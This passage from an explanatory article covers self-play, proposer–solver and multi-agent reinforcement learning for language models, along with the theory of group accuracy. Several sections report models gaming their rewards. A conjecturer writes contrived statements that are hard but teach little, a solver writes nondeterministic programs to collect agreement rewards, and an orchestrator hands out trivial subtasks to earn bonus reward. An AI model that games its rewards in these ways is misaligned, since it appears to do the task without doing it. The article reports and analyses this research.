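The opponent mattered too. Training against an opponent that made random moves failed altogether. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play, it won only 51 or 52% of games against its own recent versions throughout training, and its reasoning scores rose further. These results are better evidence than the proposer–solver results that a learning opponent helps.

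Having one model play both sides also created a technical problem. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side is less impressive. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average result b for each role in each game from the actual result R:

A = R − b

If first players average 0.4, for example, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on other tasks fell.

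It is less clear what the model learned from the games. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to identify habits of reasoning in the model's output. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This is consistent with habits carrying over from the games. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points from the same training, and a Qwen model that had already learned to reason at length gained 1.4. Much of the raw model's larger gain may have come from learning to reason carefully before answering, which other kinds of training can also teach.

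### Conjectures and proofs

Mathematical proofs suit self-play particularly well. In a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof, so whoever proposes a theorem doesn't need to know how to prove it. Researchers usually train provers through expert iteration, in which a model attempts many theorems, trains on the proofs that pass the check, and tries again. Progress slows when only hard theorems are left. At one point in an experiment in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved theorems succeeded, which left the model with almost no new proofs to train on.

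Dong and Ma added a conjecturer to supply easier steps. It is given a theorem with its proof and writes a related statement, which the prover attempts 32 times. For example, given the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it produced the more general 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ. The conjecturer then trains on the statements that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. Dong and Ma also removed statements that looked artificially complicated and gave more weight to those resembling theorems still unproved. The prover succeeded on at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more to learn from.

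Dong and Ma started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and generated 241 million proofs. The system proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with an earlier record of 13.2% for expert iteration. Its success rate on provable statements was higher, because 13 of the 20 unproved statements that Dong and Ma checked by hand were unprovable as written. On a separate test, miniF2F, the model solved 65.0% of problems within 3,200 attempts each, while DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version of the starting model solved 54.9%.

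Another team had set the earlier record with a different system, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of self-play. A second experiment, in the proof language Isabelle, is more convincing. Dong and Ma took the model at two points during self-play and continued from each in three ways: more self-play, expert iteration, or repeated attempts without further training. Self-play proved the most theorems for the same number of attempts.

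*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that the conjecturer and the prover cooperate, whereas most self-play theory concerns games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy is safe in such games, but that does not guarantee that a conjecturer will keep producing useful problems.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

Self-play often fails to produce useful training problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies and found that the conjecturer, which writes problems for the prover, learned to produce contrived ones. By the end, more than 80% of its statements had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as in the original problems. These statements were hard enough to earn a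 reward, and the prover could solve many of them, but solving them did little to help it prove its target theorems. Similarly, the bug-planting model in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents* kept planting superficial one-line bugs when given simple instructions.

Bailey and colleagues gave the conjecturer a specific unsolved theorem to work towards each time. They also added a third copy of the model, called the Guide, which scored each conjecture for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward became the product of the difficulty score and the Guide's score, so a conjecture had to score well on both. They estimated that this method would eventually solve 67.1% of 3,323 problems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. The unsolved theorems were more important, since removing them as well as the Guide made the method no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

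With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had generated about 1,900 outputs per problem during training. The result shows that long self-play can make up for a model's small size, but it doesn't show that this takes little compute.

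Self-play can also fail because the tasks have no right answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it had written. One version used a check like the one in Absolute Zero, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With this check, accuracy rose from 14% to around 70%, even when the model's predictions were rewarded for agreeing with each other rather than for being right. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including one for matching the actual output. The model had started writing programs whose output changed from one run to the next.

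Rewarding agreement without such a check is dangerous because the solver can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Accuracy was 67.4% when the check admitted no invalid tasks, 65.1% when it admitted a fifth of them, and 0.4% when it admitted two fifths. R-Zero had no outside check on problems or answers, and these results suggest that better problems might have helped it more than a better reward.

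### How long does the improvement last?

Even the stable runs in Pu and colleagues' experiments levelled off. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440, and then stopped improving. By that stage, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks were suitable for training. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) explains such plateaus by arguing that a model can keep improving only if its self-made tasks keep containing more that it can learn. It recommends letting the model grow and look for outside information.

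Bailey and colleagues kept their model improving for about 200 rounds, and they attribute this partly to keeping the solver's answers varied. With one common training method, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a problem, so it solved each problem either always or never. The difficulty reward is zero in both cases, so the conjecturer had nothing left to learn from.

Little is public about whether leading developers use self-play to train their general models. One known example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. According to Bailey and colleagues, it practises on problems from a Gemini model that does not learn during the process. In their tests, a prover trained with a fixed conjecturer (the model that writes the problems) did better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than one whose conjecturer kept learning, because it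 soon mastered the kinds of problems the fixed conjecturer wrote.

### New ability, or better use of what was there?

A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, makes this case by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

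pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics and programming. The range of problems that models could solve often narrowed during training, and the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Learning from a stronger model did add new reasoning, but self-play has no stronger model to learn from.

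*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. After training, a model solved 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong, but the untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper also reports that longer training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

One reply is that these studies used problems the models already knew too well. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the data models saw at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning let them solve new problems, even when the comparison allowed 128 attempts, but only if pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Proposer–solver training is designed to find problems at that edge, so it may be better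 than a fixed set of problems at adding ability. The main results of Absolute Zero and R-Zero cannot confirm this, because they measure how often a model's answers are right, not what it could solve with hundreds of attempts.

The theorem-proving results are stronger evidence, because a lucky guess can produce a correct numerical answer but is very unlikely to produce a valid Lean proof. Bailey and colleagues' self-play method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though self-play had twice as many attempts.

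The number of attempts the base model gets also matters. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could write almost any proof. When only 131 of 2.5 million attempts succeed, or about one in 19,000, it means little to say that the model already had the ability. A fairer test is whether training finds more proofs than the same number of attempts without training, and in Dong and Ma's Isabelle experiment it did.

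## Can agents be trained to work together?

In proposer–solver training, each role has its own reward. A team working on a common task usually gets a single reward for the joint result, which makes it harder to train because the reward doesn't show whose actions earned it. Training is also difficult because each agent's teammates keep changing as they learn.

### Changing teammates and shared credit

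Suppose two robots, A and B, unload a truck. B learns to wait at the left door because A drops its boxes there. If A then discovers that the right door is quicker, B's habit becomes useless. Changing teammates can thus undo what an agent has just learned, whereas changing opponents in a competitive game supply new challenges. Training one controller for all the agents would avoid this problem, but Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

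Suppose the team's reward is the number of boxes unloaded in an hour, and robot A unloads 8 while robot B wanders around. If 8 is better than the team's usual result, reinforcement learning makes both robots' behavior more likely, including B's wandering. Working out who deserves the reward is called credit assignment.

One remedy is to compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this idea, called difference rewards, to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. For agent i, the reward is

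Dᵢ = r(everyone's actual actions) − r(the same actions, except that i takes a default action)

The default action here is standing still. If A had stood still, the team would have unloaded nothing, so A gets 8 − 0 = 8. If B had stood still, the team would still have unloaded 8 boxes, so B gets 8 − 8 = 0. If B had blocked the door and A had managed only 5 boxes, B would get 5 − 8 = −3. The number subtracted doesn't depend on what B does, so B can raise its own reward only by raising the team's.

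These credits don't always add up to the team's reward. If two agents both press a button that needs only one press, each gets zero credit, because the other's press would have been enough.

Difference rewards normally require a simulator that can replay the hour with one robot standing still, and someone has to choose the default action. Foerster and colleagues instead trained a network, called a critic, to estimate Q, the total reward the team can expect after any combination of actions. Their method, COMA, gives agent i's action u this credit:

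creditᵢ = Q(u, others) − Σ_u′ πᵢ(u′) Q(u′, others)

Here πᵢ(u′) is the probability that the agent would have chosen action u′. The sum is therefore what the team could expect if agent i acted as it usually does and the others did what they did. Suppose the team can expect 14 boxes if B carries, 8 if B wanders and 5 if B blocks the door, and B does these things 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average is 10.4, so carrying scores +3.6, wandering −2.4 and blocking −5.4. Wandering was neutral when the default was standing still, but COMA discourages it because B does better on average.

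The agents need the critic only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on what it can see. In small StarCraft battles where units saw only part of the field, COMA did better on average than similar methods, and Foerster and colleagues report that its best agents were competitive with central controllers that saw everything.

### Team training in games

In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind reported training a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a 3D video game. They drew each agent's teammates and opponents from the population, so no agent could rely on the habits of one partner. It is hard to tell from a win or loss which actions helped, so each agent also had an internal reward for events such as picking up the flag. The internal rewards of the agents that won more gradually spread through the population. The trained agents beat strong human players.

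OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in the same year. Each agent began with rewards for its own achievements, such as collecting gold. OpenAI then mixed in the team's average reward, r̄, using a weight τ that it called "team spirit":

r′ᵢ = (1 − τ)rᵢ + τr̄

If one agent earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 1. At τ = 0, the first agent keaps all 5. At τ = 0.5, it gets 3 and each teammate gets 0.5. At τ = 1, all five get 1. OpenAI raised τ during training. A low value early on helps an agent learn what its own actions achieve, and a high value later makes it worthwhile to give up gold or die for the team. This approach depends on sensible individual rewards, which are much harder to define for a team that writes a report together.

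### From prompts to training

Most teams of language models have not learned teamwork this way. Developers write prompts that give each agent a role, and even teams that keep notes on successful strategies usually leave the models' weights unchanged. In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that this would change. It gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Research, a team of agents whose prompts specified roles such as a citations agent and fixed how many agents to create for a given kind of task.

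Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to questions for older models until training made it unnecessary. It expected developers to use some of their growing compute to train copies of a model to coordinate, because nobody can write instructions for every situation. A trained model could decide how many agents a task needs and what to do when two of them edit the same file.

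Epoch AI acknowledged limits to its forecast. Teams use more tokens, so customers may prefer a cheaper single agent. Large gains also require tasks that split into parts with little shared context. The proportion of such tasks is unknown, although Epoch AI believed most economically relevant work qualifies. It expected announcements of trained teams within a year or two, and the first major one came five months later.

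### Kimi's trained orchestrator

In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model that can create up to 100 sub-agents and give each a part of the task. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). An orchestrator decides whether to split a task, what sub-agents to create and what work to assign them. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, and the sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model.

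Freezing the sub-agents deals with both difficulties of joint training. The orchestrator's teammates no longer change while it learns. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each sub-agent did, but this matters less when training adjusts only the orchestrator. To save compute, the developers began with small sub-agents and moved to larger ones later. But frozen sub-agents never learn to be better teammates, for example by reporting what the orchestrator most needs to know.

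The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the team did the task. Using this reward alone led to what the report calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. The term r_parallel therefore rewards it for creating sub-agents. But the orchestrator could earn this reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the completion of subtasks. It could still earn both rewards by handing out trivial subtasks. The developers gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only r_perf by the end of training.

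They also limited time in a way that favors working in parallel. A task proceeds in stages, and the cost of each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps, because only the longest sub-agent run is added to the orchestrator's. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Adding ten more sub-agents to the shorter jobs doesn't change it, since the measure ignores the total amount of work. The training tasks, such as searching many independent sources, were hard to finish within the limits one step at a time. The prompts didn't tell the model to use sub-agents, but it used more of them as training went on, and its accuracy rose.

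| Test | Single Kimi K2.5 agent | Kimi K2.5 with sub-agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (broad collection of facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal test of parallel work | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast, and its advantage was greatest at the highest scores.

The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. A single agent that discarded its accumulated history when its context filled up achieved most of the improvement, scoring 74.9 on BrowseComp, only 3.5 points below the team. Much of the benefit of sub-agents on this test may therefore come from keeping each agent's context short. *Kimi K2.5* similarly describes sub-agents as a way to manage context, because each works in its own context and returns only the relevant results.

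The team was also allowed more computation than the single agent. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps on BrowseComp and each sub-agent up to 100. With the next version of the model, a team's task costs several times as much as an ordinary agent's, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The scores compare a team with a single agent, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training the orchestrator. A model without that training might have achieved part of the gain with good prompts.

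### Later orchestrators

Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes the same training method for the feature, which now appears in the Kimi app as K3 Swarm. Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents at once, but as of May 2026 neither company had disclosed whether it trained its models to coordinate.

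Training a model to work in parallel doesn't necessarily make it the best at saving time. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once but gained no more speed from them than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Running more sub-agents doesn't finish a task sooner if the extra ones wait for others or repeat their work.

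Several later methods also train only the orchestrator but give it more informative feedback. *E³-Orch* (2026) branches a task at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the results of each alternative, much as difference rewards do for an agent's actions. Its reward includes the cost of execution, which Kimi's critical steps leave out. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses written feedback from sub-agents. It gives the orchestrator its earlier situation again with the feedback added, which changes what the orchestrator would decide, and then trains it towards making those decisions without the feedback.

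The orchestrator doesn't have to be the strongest member of the team. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a small model to direct three others with 20 to 30 billion parameters each. The training questions came from a mathematics collection. As in self-play, the researchers left out questions that a model got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight.

### Training the whole team

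Other researchers also train the agents that carry out the work. The simplest way to handle teammates that change as they learn is to train one agent at a time. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) alternates between training a planner, which breaks a task into subgoals, and a second model, which turns the subgoals into actions, keeping one fixed while the other trains. The paper argues that neither step can lower the team's expected reward and that training must therefore converge.

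Alternating training may settle on a poor arrangement, however. Suppose the team scores 6 if both models use an old format for subgoals, 10 if both use a new one, and 0 if they differ. If both start with the old format, either model would drop the score to 0 by switching alone, so the team stays at 6. To reach 10, both would have to switch at once, but alternating training changes only one model at a time.

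Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three small models at the same time and had no orchestrator. In one of their tasks, a Logger, a Miner and a Smith had to make an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft. Before each turn, all three submitted a bid between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acted. The bid also determined how the agents shared credit. If rₜ is the reward at turn t and bₜ the winning bid, then

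vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁vₜ₊₁

creditₜ = (1 − bₜ)vₜ

Each agent's winning bid is the fraction of the value it receives that it passes back to the agent that acted before it. Suppose the Logger, Miner and Smith act in that order with winning bids of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the Smith's action earns 10. The Smith keeps 5 and passes 5 to the Miner, who keeps 1 and passes 4 to the Logger. The Logger keeps 3.2, and the remaining 0.8 disappears because no agent acted before the Logger. A higher bid improves an agent's chance of acting but leaves it with a smaller share.

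The agents learned to bid from comparisons of what happened when different agents took the same turn. The researchers returned to a turn that two agents had wanted, resampled the winner's bid until it was low enough for the runner-up to act, and ran the task to the end. Training then favored whichever bid had led to the higher total reward. Before reinforcement learning, the Logger took about 80% of the turns late in the pickaxe task and the Miner took 10%. Afterward, the Logger took 45% and the Miner 40%.

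Xu and colleagues compared the team with one model trained for all the roles, using the same amount of training compute. The results on new test cases were:

| Task | One model | Three jointly trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minecraft crafting, average reward | 20.3 | 41.5 |
| Robot navigation, average reward | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Research questions answered correctly | 9.0% | 21.0% |

Further tests on the pickaxe task suggest that learning to coordinate contributed a lot to the team's improvement. The team scored 15.4 before reinforcement learning, 21.5 with only the bidding trained, 27.2 with only the actions trained and 41.5 with both. The gain from training both was larger than the sum of the two separate gains. When the agents took turns during training, they barely improved. When credit depended on random numbers instead of bids, the reward reached about 31, compared with about 42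 for the full method.

This is better evidence for joint training than Kimi's scores, because the researchers matched the training compute and varied the coordination separately. But three models with separate weights have three times as many parameters as one, and all three must run to produce bids. A single model of the team's total size might have closed some of the gap. The research test also had only 50 questions. The researchers chose the roles in advance, so the agents learned when to act but not how to divide the work.

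Credit assignment remains crude in most work on language models. Of the 84 works Zhang collected, 23 assign credit or other training signals to whole agents but only two to individual messages, and only one of them estimates what would have happened if a message had not been sent. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop.

### Working with strangers

Agents that train together may learn to work only with one another, as the Hanabi agents with private conventions did. The capture-the-flag agents did better with strangers. In a tournament that put agents and people on the same teams, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. OpenAI Five could also play alongside people to some extent, although it had trained only with copies of itself. Private conventions probably matter less in these games than in Hanabi, since a teammate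 who defends the flag is useful even if the others didn't expect it.

Language models start with the advantage of sharing human languages. Joint training could erode this advantage if it rewards only the team's results, because the agents would have no reason to keep their messages clear to outsiders. A penalty for straying from ordinary language might help, as a similar penalty did in the game Diplomacy.

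The evidence for language models is still indirect. Xu and colleagues found that their trained teams learned related crafting tasks faster than a single agent did. Adding agents at run time improved results without more training, and larger teams lost less when a member was sometimes unavailable. But coping with a missing teammate is easier than working with an unfamiliar one that behaves differently. Kimi K2.6 includes a research preview called Claw Groups, in which agents from different companies work together. Claw Groups would be a more demanding test if somebody compared a trained orchestrator's performance with its own sub-agents to its performance with other companies' agents.

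Epoch AI expects that agents from different developers may eventually have competing interests as well as different habits. The methods above would then be hard to apply, because they rely on one developer setting the reward for the whole team.

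## How can a group do better than its best member?

A group can do better than its best member even if its members haven't learned to work together, and sometimes even if they don't communicate. Joint training may still help agents coordinate.

### Voting

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version of his theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that the majority is right then rises towards 100% as the (odd) number of voters grows.

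Suppose 11 voters are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has the probability

P = Σₖ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 11. This comes to 75%, 15 points better than any single voter. With 101 such voters it would be about 98%. But if each voter were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 would be right just 25% of the time.

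Equal votes work less well when some members are much better than others. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that the most accurate rule for independent votes gives each one the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The expert has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has 0.41, so six of the weaker voters would all have to agree to overrule the expert. With only two, the best possible rule is to ignore them, and the group does no better than its best member.

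### Averaging

When the answer is a number, a group can average its members' guesses. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact formula for the result:

group's squared error = average squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' guesses and the group's. Suppose the truth is 100 and two members guess 90 and 130. The group's guess is their average, 110, so its squared error is 100. The members' squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Both guesses are 20 away from 110, so the spread is 400. Subtracting the spread from the members' average squared error gives the group's squared error, 500 − 400 = 100.

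Since the spread can't be negative, the average guess is never worse than the members are on average. This guarantees weak synergy unless all the guesses are the same, but it doesn't guarantee strong synergy. In the example, the group is off by 10, and so is its better member. For two people, the average beats the better guess only if the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth and the worse one is less than three times as far off. If the second member had guessed 115 instead of 130, the group would have been off by only 2.5.

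Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a million identical networks contain no more information than one. They suggest training each network on different examples so that the networks disagree more, even though each then has less to learn from. Disagreement helps only if the networks don't become too inaccurate. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to other measures of error, including some used for classification.

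### Mistakes that members share

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but members often make the same mistakes. If n members' errors have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average, according to the textbook chapter *Random Forests*, is

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

As the group grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. However many members join, the variance never falls below r times that of a single member. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe this by saying that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Setting the formula above equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent members, gives

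m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between members | 10 members are worth | 100 members are worth | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred members are worth barely more than ten.

Voting has the same problem, and a secret ballot doesn't solve it, because voters who never talk to each other may still have heard the same lying witness. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of cases, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But a very large electorate would be right in only 80% of cases, because it would get nearly every misleading case wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia article concludes that large groups may well be more reliable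 than small ones, but that the idea of an infallible crowd is untenable.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because good models would then agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. But when most models in a group choose the same wrong option, a majority vote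 will choose it too.

On a test of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably also lowered the score.

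We can't tell from a model's accuracy alone whether voting among its copies will help. Imagine two models that each get 60% of yes-or-no questions right. One has a 60% chance of being right on every question, and a large vote among its copies would be right almost every time. The other always gets the same 60% of questions right, so a vote among its copies would still be right 60% of the time. Real models are somewhere in between.

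### Different ways of searching

Members who get stuck in different places can help each other move on. For example, six possible designs in a row might score 10, 5, 20, 30, 15 and 40. A one-step agent compares its current design with the next in the row, a two-step agent compares its design with the one two places along, and each moves only if it finds an improvement. Starting from the first design, the one-step agent stops at 10 and the two-step agent stops at 20, as would ten copies of the two-step agent working together. If the two different agents take turns on the same design, the two-step agent moves to 20, the one-step agent to 30, and the two-step agent to 40.

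Lu Hong and Scott Page used a larger model of this kind in 2004 to argue that diversity can beat ability. Each agent used its own set of step sizes to search a ring of random values. A group of randomly chosen agents found slightly better values than a group of the agents that did best alone, because the best agents used similar steps and got stuck at the same points. Hong and Page also proved a theorem giving conditions under which this happens.

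The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions. It assumes that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, some agent can find an improvement, and a large enough random group will always include such an agent. The "best" group, meanwhile, is chosen from such a large pool that it consists of copies of a single agent. Patrick Grim and colleagues showed in 2019 that the simulation result also depends on the values being random. On a random landscape, skill at one problem barely predicts skill at the next, so the best agents have no real expertise. When the landscapes were smoother, groups of the best agents could outperform random groups.

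So the theorem doesn't show that diverse groups generally beat able ones, but its "best" group looks a lot like a team of agents running on one strong model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how alike such agents can be. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light, or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

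Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Similar choices can help when agents need to settle on one option without talking, such as a common file format, but they are a disadvantage when agents need to explore different possibilities. A developer can give copies different starting points or methods, though a single agent could often try the same methods in turn. In the row of designs, for example, one agent that looked both one and two places ahead would also reach 40.

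### Dividing the work

Adam Smith's 1776 account of a pin factory is the classic example of the division of labor. Ten workers who split the job into operations made about 48,000 pins a day, while one untrained worker alone might not have made 20. Smith attributed the gain to practice, the time saved by not switching between operations, and the machines that specialised workers invented.

Copies of a model don't gain dexterity from repeating one operation, but they can save time by working in parallel. The time saved depends on how much of the job they can split up. If 2 hours of a 10-hour job have to happen in sequence, five agents need at least 2 + 8/5 = 3.6 hours, and no number of agents can finish in less than 2 hours.

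The psychologist Ivan Steiner summarised what goes wrong in groups with a simple equation in 1972:

actual productivity = potential productivity − losses from faulty process

He divided these process losses into poor coordination and weaker motivation. In Max Ringelmann's early rope-pulling experiments, eight people pulling together produced only about half of their combined individual force. Some of this loss came from bad timing, but later experiments found that blindfolded people pulling alone also pulled less hard when they believed others were pulling with them.

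Agents may not slack off in this way, but they do have to coordinate. Five agents form 10 pairs that might need to talk, and 50 agents form 1,225. Work can also suffer each time one agent passes it to another. If each handover has a 5% chance of losing something essential, a job passed along a line of ten agents arrives intact only 63% of the time. A central agent reduces the number of conversations but may become a bottleneck.

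### Checking one another's work

Suppose an agent solves 70% of a set of problems. A second agent checks the answers, catching 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejecting 10% of the right ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 63 right ones and sends back 31, of which 24 are wrong. The first agent then retries those 31 problems. If it has a 70% chance on each new attempt, it gets about 22 right, and the total rises to 85%. A checker that tended to miss the same errors as the solver, and caught only 20% of them, would raise the total to just 72%.

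Kim and colleagues found this weakness when they used language models to judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underestimated stronger models, since a judge whose own answer is wrong will mark the right one as wrong. A proof checker or test suite has no such bias toward a model's mistakes.

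Checking helps most when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. If each of four members has an independent 30% chance of finding the answer, and the group always recognises it, the group succeeds 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). A perfect router would also score 76%, while the best member alone would score 30%. But if the members are copies of one model, a single agent that made four attempts and checked each one would do just as well as the group.

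### Facts that only one member knows

Members with different information can reach conclusions that none of them could have reached alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed how easily a group can fail to do this. They give an example in which seven facts favor option A and four equally important facts favor option B:

| Member | Facts favoring A | Facts favoring B |
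| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

Each group member sees three facts in favor of option A and four in favor of option B, so they all prefer B at first. They would discover that A is better only by pooling what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

In one experiment, students met in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities and the others had four each. When every student had read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose the best one. In other groups, each student knew only two of the best candidate's good qualities, though together they knew all eight. These groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred beforehand.

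Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. A review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), summarised in *Consilience* (2026), confirmed that groups discuss shared information much more than unshared information. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less information when they believe the problem has a demonstrably correct answer.

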